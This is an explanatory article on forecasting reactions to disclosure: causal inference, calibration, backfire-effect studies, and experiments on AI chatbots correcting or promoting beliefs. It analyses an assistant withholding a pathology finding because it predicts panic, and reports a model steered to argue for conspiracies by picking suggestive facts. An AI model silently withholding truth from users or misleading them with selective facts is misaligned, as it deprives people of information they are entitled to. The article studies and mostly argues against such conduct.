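# AI forecasts of how people react to being told the truth

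## What is being forecast, and what decision depends on it

A reaction forecast gives the probability or size of a person's or group's reaction to disclosure, which means telling them something true that bears on their beliefs or choices. People often make such forecasts informally. A doctor who softens a prognosis, for example, is usually acting on one. A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also estimate how a user will take an answer before giving it, and can then soften the answer, postpone it or leave part of it out. Whether it should do so depends partly on ethics and partly on how accurate the forecasts are. Their accuracy is hard to check because nobody sees how the same person would have reacted had the model chosen differently.

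Suppose a patient's biopsy shows that cancer is likely. The hospital posts the pathology report to her online record some days before her appointment, and she pastes the text into an assistant and asks what it means. The assistant predicts that she will panic and miss the appointment, and it has to decide what to write back.

The patient is invented, but her situation is common. Since April 2021, a US law has required hospitals to release test results as soon as they are available, and many patients now read them before their doctors do, as Malcom explains in *People find medical test results hard to understand, increasing overall worry*. Most patients seem to want immediate access. KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* cites a 2023 survey in which 96% wanted it even if nobody had reviewed the record. The health research nonprofit KFF (2026) polled 1,343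 American adults and found that 19% had used AI in the past year to explain tests, lab results or diagnoses. Among those who had used AI for health information of any kind, 28% said a major reason was that they received results before they could discuss them with a provider.

### Three forecasts in one thought

Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to tell someone the truth, and its reason for staying silent is that "she will panic and miss the appointment." This predicts only what she will do if the assistant tells her. The assistant also has to predict what she will do if it doesn't, because the decision depends on the difference between the two.

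Some notation distinguishes them. Let Y be 1 if she misses the appointment and 0 if she attends. Y(1) is the value of Y if the assistant tells her, and Y(0) is the value if it does not. The treatment effect of disclosure on her is Y(1) − Y(0). If it is 1, telling her causes her to miss the appointment. If it is 0, telling her doesn't change whether she attends, and if it is −1, she attends only if she is told. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined effects this way, with slightly different symbols, and credited the approach to the statistician Donald Rubin.

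We can observe only one of the two values. Once the assistant has explained the report, we can't see how the same patient would have reacted without the explanation. Staying silent today and telling her tomorrow doesn't solve this, because by tomorrow she will have spent a day not knowing. Holland named the difficulty the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". In his example, a ten-year-old spends a year on a new arithmetic course, and the end-of-year test can't show what the child would have scored after the standard course. Flicking a light switch on and off allows a comparison only if we assume the room stays the same from one moment to the next, and few people would assume that of a frightened patient. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes the limit as logical and not merely statistical, so collecting more data about her would not remove it.

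The average effect of explaining the report is easier to estimate than the effect on one patient. If an assistant explained it to some patients and not to others, at random, the difference in outcomes between the two groups would estimate the average effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients who get the explanation miss their appointments, compared with 8% of those who don't. The average effect is 2 percentage points. An assistant that forecasts a 10% risk for a patient it tells is correct, but if it attributes the whole 10% to the explanation, it overstates the harm fivefold. The averages also don't show how many patients the explanation harms. It might keep 2 patients in 100 away and change nothing for the rest, or it might keep 10 away and bring in 8 others who would have stayed at home. Both possibilities produce the same two percentages.

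Figures with no comparison group are common. KFF found in a poll that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor. The poll doesn't show how the AI's answers affected their behaviour, because the same people might have gone to the doctor more or less often without the AI.

Researchers can at least ask a language model to predict both outcomes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers give a model a person's background characteristics and a description of one experimental condition, then ask how that person would respond. They can forecast the effect by doing this for both "told" and "not told" and subtracting the second prediction from the first. But Hullman and colleagues point out that small prediction errors can badly bias the estimated effect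 when the errors vary with the thing under study. In the invented example, a model that predicts 12% for patients who are told (2 points too high) and 6% for the others (2 points too low) gives an estimate of 6 points, three times the true effect.

Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so the assistant also has to forecast what happens if it doesn't explain the report. The patient already has the report open. She can search online for its worst-sounding word or paste the text into a different assistant, and a vague reply may itself frighten her. An assistant that expects panic if it explains and calm if it doesn't has probably set Y(0), her distress without the explanation, too low.

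### Belief, distress and behaviour

Disclosure backfires when it makes an outcome worse than it would otherwise have been, so the word means little until someone names the outcome. An explanation could make the patient's beliefs less accurate, for example if she takes "likely" to mean certain and untreatable, or decides that the laboratory mixed up the samples. In The Medical Republic's *The case to change pathology results*, the Perth pathologist Michael Page describes patients who put their results into Google or ChatGPT before seeing a doctor and drew the wrong conclusion, leaving some too anxious and others too complacent. Page calls these anecdotes, and they concern results read out of context, a mistake that a good explanation might correct. Disclosure could also make the patient more distressed than she would have been, or lead her to act against her own interests, such as by staying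 away from care.

A patient can be distressed by a result and still keep her appointment. Fear might keep her at home, or it might make her call the clinic within the hour. In *ChatGPT helped this woman figure out she had cancer*, Mayern tells the story of Pippa Collins-Gould, a 29-year-old from Cambridge who in 2025 found her surgery results in her online record before her consultant had spoken to her. She was "really quite lost", as she put it, and gave the report to ChatGPT, which identified a thyroid cancer. She was upset and angry with the hospital, but she still went to see the consultant, who confirmed the diagnosis. One case proves little about other patients, and nobody knows what she would have done if ChatGPT had avoided answering.

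The assistant's prediction treats panicking and missing the appointment as the same outcome. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients panic when they get the explanation, that 10 of those 60 stay away, and that everyone else attends. The assistant should then forecast a 60% chance of panic and a 10% chance of a missed appointment. If it uses 60% for both, its forecast of a missed appointment is six times too high.

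A usable reaction forecast needs a date as well as an outcome. If the assistant says nothing, her doctor will presumably give her the diagnosis at the appointment, so a month later she knows either way. Silence therefore postpones much of the distress it seems to prevent, and measuring her fear on the first evening will almost always make silence look better. For the difference to last, silence must have some further effect, such as a missed appointment that delays treatment or a loss of trust when she works out that the assistant knew.

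### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Good probability forecasts have both calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 30% of events given a 30% probability occur. They discriminate well when they assign higher risk to people who react badly than to people who do not.

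Suppose a hundred patients all get the explanation and ten of them then miss their appointments. The base rate, or the share of the whole group that reacts badly, is 10%. One assistant forecasts a 10% risk for every patient. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish the ten who will miss their appointments from the rest. A second assistant forecasts 90% for each of those ten and 60% for each of the other ninety. It ranks the patients perfectly, but its forecasts average 63%, far above the base rate. If it withholds the explanation whenever its forecast is above 50%, it withholds it from all hundred patients, ninety of whom would have kept their appointments after hearing it.

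The usual measure of discrimination cannot detect this failure. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) considers every pair of people in which one had the event and the other did not, and defines the measure as the proportion of pairs in which the forecaster gave the higher risk to the person who had the event. The uniform 10% scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the second assistant scores 1, which is perfect. The measure depends only on the order of the forecasts, so dividing every forecast by 100 would leave it unchanged.

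*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year heart disease risk that other researchers had tested on two million British patients. The models ranked patients by risk almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. But the model with the slightly higher AUC overestimated risk, and at the customary 20% threshold for treatment it selected 206 men in every 1,000, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model. If an assistant used a similarly miscalibrated forecast to decide when to withhold the truth, it would withhold it from nearly twice as many people as a well-calibrated assistant would, even if both ranked people equally well.

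A single number that responds to both qualities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything but their honest estimate. In its common modern form the Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better and 0 is perfect. If the forecast is f and the event's true rate is p, the expected score is

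p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Take the assistant that forecasts a 60% risk of a missed appointment when the true rate is 10%. Its expected score is 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.34. Had it forecast 10%, the score would have been 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. (Brier's own version adds up the gaps for the event and for its absence, which doubles these to 0.68 and 0.18.) The rearranged formula shows where the difference comes from. The term p(1 − p), here 0.09, is uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true rate, and the other 0.25 is the square of the 50-point error. Since that square is smallest when f equals p, a forecaster cannot expect to gain by shading the number in either direction.

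When a reaction is rare, almost any forecaster looks good on the raw score. An assistant that declares a missed appointment impossible for every patient scores 0.10, hardly worse than the 0.09 for stating the base rate. The sensible comparison is therefore with a forecaster who knows only the base rate. By that standard the assistant with the perfect ranking does very badly, because its forecasts of 90% and 60% score 0.325. But once someone has checked those forecasts against outcomes, they can read 90% as "will miss" and 60% as "will attend", and the forecasts become perfect. Relabelling can't help the assistant that gives everyone 10%, because, as Van Calster and colleagues note of the standard method of recalibration, adjusting the numbers while keeping their order cannot improve discrimination.

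All of these scores compare the forecast with an observed outcome, which is Y(1) for patients who get the explanation. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) cannot be observed for any one person, so an assistant could have an excellent Brier score on the patients it tells and still be wrong about how telling affects them.

### The options between telling and lying

So far the assistant has had two choices, to tell or not to tell. In practice it has more, and its developers expect it to weigh them. Anthropic lists "balancing honesty with compassion" among the trade-offs that its constitution for Claude gives advice on. In the case of the patient with the pathology report, the assistant's options are roughly as follows.

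| Option | What the assistant does | What she is aware of afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full telling | Explains that the report points to cancer, and what is still unconfirmed | The finding |
| Telling with support | Gives the same facts, with questions for the appointment and someone to call tonight | The finding, and what to do next |
| Asking first | Asks whether she wants the meaning now or from her doctor | That she has a choice |
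| Delaying | Puts off the explanation until a stated time | That an explanation is coming, and when |
| Saying that it is holding something back | Explains the routine parts and tells her it is leaving the main finding to her doctor | That there is a gap, and who can fill it |
| Silent omission | Explains the routine parts and passes over the main finding | Nothing about the gap |
| Falsehood | Tells her that the report shows nothing worrying | Something untrue |

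Withholding means not volunteering known information, or not giving it in answer to a question, and is distinct from stating a falsehood. Delaying information, openly holding it back and silently omitting it are all forms of withholding. They differ in whether the patient can respond, since a patient who knows that something is missing can insist on hearing it or go elsewhere. In this case silent omission is also close to falsehood, because she has asked what the report means, and a reply that covers only the routine parts suggests that the report contains nothing else.

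Medical ethics draws the main line in the same place. Under the code of the AMA, the largest association of American doctors, withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent is unacceptable except in an emergency that leaves the patient unable to make an informed decision. Doctors may spread information over time, and they should honour a genuine request not to hear it. Any delay should follow "a definite plan", so that it does not become permanent. Collins-Gould's hospital had such a plan. It held possible cancer results for 21 days so that staff could deliver the news in person. A delay like this protects the patient only if staff then deliver the news, and the hospital apologised because nobody had done so within the 21 days.

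If an assistant asks "do you want to know?" only when the news is bad, the question gives the news away. The AMA advises asking about preferences before the information exists, if possible. An assistant could come close to that by asking everyone who pastes in a test result the same question, whatever the result.

Each of these options has its own potential outcome, so a forecast that a blunt explanation will cause harm is not enough to justify silence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of patients miss the appointment after a blunt explanation, 8% after silent omission, and 6% after an explanation that comes with a phone number and a list of questions. An assistant that compared only the first two would withhold the information, even though the explanation with support would lead to fewer missed appointments. Even if silence had the lowest figure, the assistant would still have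 to weigh the appointments it saved against what the other patients lose by not knowing.

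## How often telling people the truth backfires

An assistant that expects a true statement to backfire needs to know how often true statements do. The evidence on belief is fairly clear. In most experiments since 2005, people who received a correction ended up, on average, closer to the truth than people who didn't, and researchers who looked for the opposite effect have mostly not found it. The evidence on distress and behaviour is patchier. Telling people about a risk can do real harm, but some of the most alarming figures are counts of what happened after bad news, with no estimate of what would have happened without it.

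### The Iraq experiment and the attempts to repeat it

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the backfire effect famous. In four experiments in 2005 and 2006, people read a mock news article containing a misleading claim from a politician. Some read a version that also corrected the claim. Everyone then rated their agreement with the misperception on a five-point scale.

One article concerned the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the US invasion. Nyhan and Reifler expected the effect of a correction to depend on the reader's politics, so they modelled agreement with the misperception as

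b₀ + b₁C + b₂I + b₃(C × I) + b₄K

where C is 1 for readers who saw the correction and 0 for the rest, I is ideology on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, and K is political knowledge. For a reader with ideology I, the correction changes agreement by b₁ + b₃I. If that sum is negative the correction works, and if it is positive the correction backfires. Among conservatives it backfired: 32% of those who saw no correction agreed that Iraq had the weapons, compared with 64% of those who saw one. Nyhan and Reifler's explanation is that people argue in their heads against news they dislike, and can finish with more reasons for their old view than they had at the start.

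That doubling came from very few people. According to the blog post *5 Things You Should Know About the "Backfire Effect"* by Graph Paper Diaries, the sample was 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative. That is about 33 conservatives, or 16 or 17 for each version of the article if they split evenly. With groups that small, a difference of 32 points has a standard error of about 17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or twice as large. Nyhan and Reifler tested the Iraq belief again in their second round, and took the result as evidence that people more readily give up a belief that suits them once the press and the public have discredited it. Across the four experiments, they report that corrections "frequently" failed to reduce misperceptions in the group inclined to hold them, which is disappointing but leaves people no worse informed than if they had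 seen no correction. They also report that misperceptions increased in "several" cases.

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. They chose polarised topics on which backfire should appear if it exists, and found no correction that triggered it. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved factual beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

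Poynter (2016) reported that in an earlier version of the work, with 8,100 people and 36 topics, Wood and Porter had found backfire on only one topic, Iraq's weapons. If corrections had no effect, a conventional significance test would still show a reversal on about one topic in 36 by chance. But that reversal would be unlikely to fall by chance on the topic where the effect was first reported, so something about that belief or the wording of that correction may have mattered.

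Guess and Coppock looked for what they call "backlash", a closely related effect in which people become more attached to an opinion after seeing evidence against it. They didn't find it either. Nyhan later argued that backfire does not explain why political misperceptions last so long.

Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, point out that many studies claiming one kind of backfire show only that corrections wear off. Belief in the false claim drops after the correction, then gradually rises back towards where it started. An assistant that checked a user's beliefs soon after correcting them and again the following week could mistake this rise for a backfire, although the user might still be better informed than if it had said nothing.

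### Corrections that introduce the falsehood

Researchers have proposed repetition, as well as political loyalty, as a reason corrections might backfire. A correction usually has to repeat the false claim to deny it, and people tend to find claims more believable when they have heard them before. An assistant runs this risk whenever it warns a user about a myth the user may never have heard.

Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated an experiment they consider one of the best pieces of evidence for this kind of backfire. In the original, Pluviano and colleagues gave 120 people either one of three kinds of pro-vaccine material or unrelated healthcare fact sheets. A week later, a list of vaccine myths paired with facts seemed to have backfired on both belief and intended behaviour. Those who had read it seemed to believe more strongly than the comparison group in vaccine side effects and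 a link with autism, and seemed less willing to vaccinate.

Ecker and colleagues ran the repeat with 380 participants in the UK. They added a version that listed the myths with only a label calling them myths, because a correction with so little to remember should be especially prone to backfire. They also measured each outcome with seven questions instead of the one Pluviano and colleagues had used. This time the list of myths and facts reduced misconceptions. None of the materials raised misconceptions above those of the comparison group, either immediately or a week later. Ecker and colleagues had planned their sample to detect medium-sized differences, so they could have missed a slight backfire from one of the other materials.

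If familiarity is the problem, it should be worst for claims that people have never heard. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) therefore used obscure claims. Some participants saw only a fact-check, which repeated a claim and marked it false without explaining why. Others saw neither the claims nor the fact-checks, much like users of an assistant that never raises the subject. After a week, when people might remember a claim but forget that it was marked false, the researchers asked questions that would reveal whether they believed it. The results varied somewhat across three experiments with 1,718 people, but overall, those who saw the fact-checks had no stronger misconceptions than those who saw nothing.

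Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tried a more natural kind of denial. In one of their invented news stories, a football club leaves its star winger out of an important match, and the chairman says this is not because of a failed drug test. Some readers had seen no earlier suggestion that he had failed one. The denial did not make them rely more on the false explanation, either immediately or after a week, even though the story gave no other reason for the player's absence and so might have made them wonder about drugs.

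A third experiment by Prike and colleagues used stories chosen to make readers doubt the correction, and found mixed evidence that it backfired. They still advise issuing corrections, with a low risk of backfire as long as people are not sceptical of the corrections. *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Reinero and colleagues in which fact-checks were more likely to backfire when they came from political opponents. So a forecast of backfire is more plausible if it is based on the user's distrust of the assistant than if it is based only on the topic being sensitive.

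Wack and colleagues ran their own test around the 2024 Olympics, with 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa. They used false claims from real online posts, on subjects including transgender athletes and security threats. After the Games, people who had seen fact-checks of those claims were no more likely to believe them, with a negligible difference of 0.048 standard deviations. They were slightly more likely to think that other people believed the claims, a small backfire of 0.125 standard deviations, or roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 55th.

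Records of what people do online support the same conclusion, but more weakly. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (Seki, Murata and colleagues, 2026) studied 478,089 reposts on X about vaccine "shedding", the unsupported claim that vaccinated people give off substances that harm those around them. Three Japanese medical societies publicly denied the claim on 21 October 2024. Reposting of anti-vaccine messages then fell more sharply than reposting of pro-vaccine ones, mainly because anti-vaccine users stopped reposting rather than because committed opponents changed sides. But posting on the subject had already peaked on 3 October, so the decline might have continued without the denial.

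### How noise creates apparent backfire

The experiments above compare averages. The share of people who move away from the truth after a correction might be more useful to an assistant deciding what to tell one user. Researchers sometimes report this share as a "backfire rate", but it can be high even when a correction has helped everyone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate a belief from 0 to 100 and that a correction moves every one of them exactly 5 points towards the truth. People don't give the same answer twice, even when their belief hasn't changed. They misread a question or settle on 60 one day and 70 the next. Suppose these fluctuations give the measured change a standard deviation of 15 points and follow a bell curve. A person will then seem to move away from the truth whenever the fluctuation is more than 5 points in the wrong direction. The probability of that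 is

P(change < 0) = Φ(−5/15) ≈ 0.37

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. About 37% of people appear to backfire, and the true number is zero.

The apparent backfire rate depends heavily on how noisy the measurement is. With noise of 5 points it would be 16%, and with noise of 30 points it would be 43%. Asking several questions and averaging the answers reduces the noise. If seven questions had independent errors of the same size, averaging would cut the noise from 15 points to 5.7 and the apparent backfire rate to 19%. Real questions overlap, so their errors aren't fully independent and the gain is smaller. Still, this is one reason to trust the seven-question vaccine experiment more than the original experiment, which used single questions.

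The percentage of people who seem to move away from the truth after a correction doesn't mean much without a comparison group. If another group gets no correction and its members' true beliefs don't change, the same noise in their answers will make 50% of them seem to move away from the truth. The lower figure of 37% in the corrected group would then be evidence that the correction works. Both percentages would be lower on a coarse scale, because many people would give the same answer twice.

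*When Truth Misleads* (Müller and Holzinger, 2026) reports a backfire rate of 39.3% for conventional fact-checking. This looks like strong support for having an assistant hold back the truth. The paper proposes tailoring corrections to a person's "epistemic phase", a score built from answers about trust in institutions, science, conspiracies and alternative medicine. The participants were 45 students at an Austrian university. One group read a short fact-check, a second compared how the claim would be judged from several perspectives, including sceptical ones, and a third read nothing and wrote down its own arguments for and against. All three groups rated each claim from 0 to 10 before and after.

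The 39.3% is 22 of 56 before-and-after pairs of ratings in the fact-check group. In the group that read nothing, 25.9% of the pairs also moved the wrong way, so most of the headline rate appears without any fact-check. The difference is about 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points if each pair is treated as coming from a different person. Each student rated several claims, so the real margin is wider. The average changes in the three groups did not differ significantly either (p = 0.44). The analysis also has 158 pairs, although 45 students rating three claims each should give at most 135.

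A more serious problem is what counts as moving away from the truth. The results treat the third claim, about mRNA vaccines and DNA, as true. The appendix gives the claim that students actually rated as "Vaccines alter the human genetic material", labels it false, and reproduces a fact-check that refutes it. If the appendix is right, a student who read the fact-check and stopped believing the claim went into the analysis as a case of backfire. Reversing the sign of the published averages for that claim changes the overall picture:

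| Group | Pairs of ratings | Share that moved "away" | Average change as published | Average change if the vaccine claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check | 56 | 39.3% | −0.39 | +0.57 |
| Several perspectives | 44 | 13.6% | 0.00 | +0.09 |
| Own arguments only | 58 | 25.9% | −0.14 | 0.00 |

With that one change, fact-checking goes from the worst of the three approaches to the best. Another claim, that city trees significantly reduce air pollution, raises a similar doubt. Müller and Holzinger score it as true, but the fact-check says that the effect is limited and that trees can make the air worse in narrow streets. Students who read that and believed the claim a little less were following the evidence. On the remaining claim, that 5G damages health, ratings moved 1 point towards the truth in the fact-check group, compared with 0.32 in the group that read nothing. The experiment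 gives no good reason to expect that four in ten people will believe the truth less after being told it.

### When an AI does the talking

People might react differently to an AI than to a news article, because they can argue with it and it can reply. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, suggest that backfire may be more common in conversations with chatbots. They asked 336 Americans how much the government should spend on defence, on an eight-point scale, before and after a chat with one of three chatbots. One argued for cuts, one argued for increases and one stayed neutral. The chatbots gave accurate facts, but two were trying to persuade, so the study did not test how people react when a false belief is corrected.

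On average, people moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Ratings fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for cuts, fell by 0.25 with the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for more spending. The difference between the two drops is too small to rule out chance. The case for backfire comes from people whose politics clashed with the chatbot's message. Of 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 came out wanting more spending, only three more than the 9 of 35 who did so after talking to the neutral chatbot.

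The figure for liberals mostly reflects people who disagreed with the chatbot and kept their opinions. Wise and colleagues count 32 of the 62 liberals who faced the pro-spending chatbot as cases of backfire because they argued with it and restated their opposition. Those 32 did not change their ratings. Only 7 of the 62 (11%) lowered their ratings, compared with 13% of liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot. The experiment still can't rule out backfire. Some liberals had already chosen the lowest rating, so any hardening of their views would not show up. The analysis also leaves out 178 of the 514 people recruited, for reasons that include connection errors and too short a conversation, and anyone who quit in annoyance would be among those excluded.

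Much larger experiments have tested AI on false beliefs directly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, from a starting average of 55.

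In the same experiment, belief in the conspiracy rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, and participants finished 5.8 points below where they had started. Most of that fall reversed the rise that the first conversation had caused minutes earlier. Learning that the AI had misled them also gave participants a good reason to drop the belief, whatever the rebuttal contained. The 12.1 points is therefore a better guide to the effect of an AI correcting a belief that a person already held.

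Even the 12.1 points is a before-and-after change. Costello and colleagues left out a control group that didn't discuss the conspiracy because, in earlier experiments of the same kind, people who talked to an AI about something else showed almost no change. Those earlier results make the estimate more credible than an ordinary before-and-after comparison, although the comparison group comes from other studies. Later experiments gave similar or larger results. Arguing against the conspiracy lowered belief by 17.1 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 18.5 with Grok 4 and 25.3 with Gemini 3 Pro.

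People did not seem to resent being corrected. Their trust in AI rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the model argued against their conspiracy theory, although it rose more (0.52 points) when the model argued in favour. Political identity, religiosity and age did not reliably predict how much someone's belief would change, so this data gives an assistant little reason to predict resistance from a user's politics. People who trusted AI more changed their belief more in either direction. However, all the participants had been unsure of their theory, and committed believers might react differently.

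The same research shows that true statements can mislead people when context is left out. In one experiment the researchers told the model to argue for the conspiracy using only accurate information. In about 15% of conversations it did not argue for it, and often argued against it instead. Across all the conversations, belief in the conspiracy still rose by 4.6 points on average, although fact-checkers would have rejected few of the model's claims. The model had picked suggestive facts and left out their context. The risk of misleading people this way is a reason for an assistant to include the missing context rather than leave out more.

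### Harms to health, choices and trust

People can fully believe a true statement and still be worse off for hearing it. Researchers have studied several harms of this kind, and the studies differ most in whether they include people who were not told.

Accurate beliefs do not always lead to the choices the speaker hoped for. Seki and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Nyhan and colleagues in which corrections reduced misperceptions about vaccines without necessarily making people more willing to be vaccinated. Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that candid information about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Whether a forecaster would count this as backfiring depends on whether they look at acceptance or trust.

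Petersen and colleagues compared candour with vague reassurance, which is useful because it resembles a choice an assistant often has. Their result does not show what would happen if authorities said nothing. It also leaves open whether lower acceptance harms the person who declines. Someone who declines a vaccine because they misunderstood a rare risk is worse off, while someone who declines after weighing a true drawback may have made a poor choice or a reasonable one. Both count the same in the uptake figure.

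Warnings about side effects can cause some of the symptoms they describe. Doctors call this the nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect. A patient who expects nausea or headaches is more likely to feel them, or to blame the drug for ones that would have come anyway. Researchers can test for this by giving everyone the same treatment and warning only a randomly chosen group. The case against disclosure has more direct support for this harm than for any other discussed here.

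The effect is still limited to symptoms that expectation can produce or magnify. A patient who has never heard of a dangerous side effect may not recognise it in time, and an experiment that counts only reported symptoms would miss that harm. An assistant can also soften the warning by explaining that most people who take the drug never have a given side effect, as long as it makes clear which symptoms need urgent help.

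Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire by changing how the adviser behaves. In experiments on financial and other advice, advisers who reveal that they profit from a recommendation sometimes give more biased advice than those who keep quiet, perhaps because they feel they have given fair warning. The people they advise may not discount the advice enough to offset the added bias, and can also feel pressure to follow it because refusing would look like an accusation. Researchers decide who discloses, so these experiments do compare telling with not telling. But a forecast of how the listener will react would miss much of the problem, because the adviser's behavior changes first.

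The most serious figures are for cancer diagnoses. Studies of medical records have found that people recently diagnosed with cancer are more likely to die by suicide or from heart disease than people without a diagnosis, and that the risk is highest in the first days and weeks. This timing suggests that the shock of the news contributes to some of these deaths. An assistant would be careless to ignore this risk when talking to a frightened patient.

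However, these studies compare what happens to people after a cancer diagnosis with what happens to people without cancer. To measure the effect of being told, researchers would need patients with the same cancer who hadn't been told, and it would be unethical to create such a group by deceiving patients at random. Besides having received bad news, some newly diagnosed patients are in pain or about to have surgery. Some may have learned of the cancer only because they were already in hospital with a failing heart, and the records would count their deaths as deaths soon after bad news.

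A large relative increase can also leave the risk to one person very small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 people in a million die by suicide in an ordinary week and that the rate is ten times higher in the week after a diagnosis. That makes 36 extra deaths per million patients, which is serious for a health service that could offer them support. But a forecaster who knows only that a patient has just received a diagnosis should put her risk of suicide that week at 0.004%. Even if the news caused all 36 extra deaths, an assistant that withheld the diagnosis might only delay the risk until her doctor told her.

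## How well people predict reactions to honesty

People tend to expect honesty to go worse than it does. Human forecasts are the obvious benchmark for a language model's, and they also appear in the text models learn from. Novels, advice columns and professional guidance often say that someone could not bear to hear the truth, and a model trained on them may learn their pessimism along with their tact. There is good evidence that people are too pessimistic about honesty in ordinary conversations with people they know. The evidence on medical information points the same way, but most of it compares what staff feared with what a different group later reported.

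### Experiments in being honest

*You can handle the truth* (Levine and Cohen, 2018) compared what people expected from honesty with what happened when people tried it. The paper defined honesty as "speaking in accordance with one's own beliefs, thoughts and feelings". This is broader than disclosure because it includes someone's opinion of a friend's new boyfriend as well as facts the friend needs to know.

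In their field experiment, they randomly assigned people to focus on being honest, being kind, or being conscious of how they communicated, in every conversation with everyone in their lives for three days. Other participants only imagined doing one of these things and predicted how it would go. Honesty was more enjoyable and meaningful than predicted. It also made people feel more connected to others and harmed their relationships less than predicted. Predictions about kindness and conscious communication did not show the same error, so participants weren't just pessimistic about any unusual three-day task. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine works, people had expected honesty to make them unhappier than kindness would.

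These reports came from the people being honest, and the people they spoke to might have described the three days differently. Participants also chose which truths to tell, so they could have been honest throughout while avoiding the subjects most likely to upset someone. Because some people made the predictions and others lived through the three days, the experiment measures the average error of a group and can't show whether anyone could predict which of their own conversations would go badly.

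In two laboratory experiments, researchers asked both speakers and listeners about specific conversations. In one, according to Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)*, participants honestly answered personal and potentially difficult questions in front of someone close to them. In the other, they gave such a person honest negative feedback. In both experiments, speakers found the conversation more pleasant and felt closer to the other person afterwards than they had predicted. Listeners also reacted less negatively than speakers had expected. Levine and Cohen think people misjudge honesty because they overestimate how badly others will take it. An AI assistant that stays silent because it expects someone to panic may be making the same mistake.

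The laboratory pairs were willing to come in together and talk. A couple about to separate, or two sisters who no longer speak, would probably not have signed up, and their conversations might have gone as badly as people feared. The pairs who did come had a relationship to soften the criticism, which an assistant talking to a stranger does not have. The averages also don't show how often a conversation went badly wrong. If, for example, people expected 20 conversations in 100 to end in tears and only 5 did, they would be far too pessimistic, but those 5 would still matter.

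Later research mostly supports this. Le and Chopik's *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society* reviews research in which difficult conversations and negative feedback at work strengthened relationships and helped the recipient improve, especially when the speaker took care to make the message easy to accept. Kardas, Kumar and Epley found a similar error with secrets, where people who revealed something discreditable about themselves expected harsher judgment than they received. Le et al. (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, studied romantic partners when one asked the other to change. Honesty was correlated with better outcomes even when partners misjudged how honest the other was being, though this may be because happy couples find it easier to be honest.

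The same review describes cases in which honesty does hurt. Telling someone that you dislike their present or their cooking can damage the relationship for no benefit, and a kind lie may be better. The listener can't do much with the truth in these cases, whereas a patient has decisions to make about a biopsy result.

### Sweden opens its psychiatric notes

Giving patients access to their medical records provides something close to a natural test, because staff have often said beforehand how they expected patients to react. Sweden began letting patients read their records online in 2012, but exempted psychiatry as too sensitive. In October 2015 the southern region of Skåne became the first to include adult psychiatry. For *Open Notes in Swedish Psychiatric Care (Part 1)*, Petersson and Erlingsdóttir (2018) surveyed the staff in the weeks before the change, and 871 of 3,017 replied. Of those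 who answered the question about worry, 58.1% agreed that, among those who read their notes, "a majority of patients will worry more." Nearly half expected a greater risk of threats and violence.

The researchers surveyed the same workforce again in spring 2017, about eighteen months later, and 699 of 2,521 replied. Petersson and Erlingsdóttir (2018), in *Open Notes in Swedish Psychiatric Care (Part 2)*, found that 33.5% now said that patients who read their notes worried more. This looks like a fear that experience had partly corrected. But the staff's hopes shrank just as much:

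| Staff who agreed that patients who read their notes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| worry more | 58.1% | 33.5% |
| find the notes more confusing than helpful | 52.7% | 24.6% |
| feel more in control of their care | 44.4% | 23.5% |
| trust the member of staff more | 27.4% | 14.2% |

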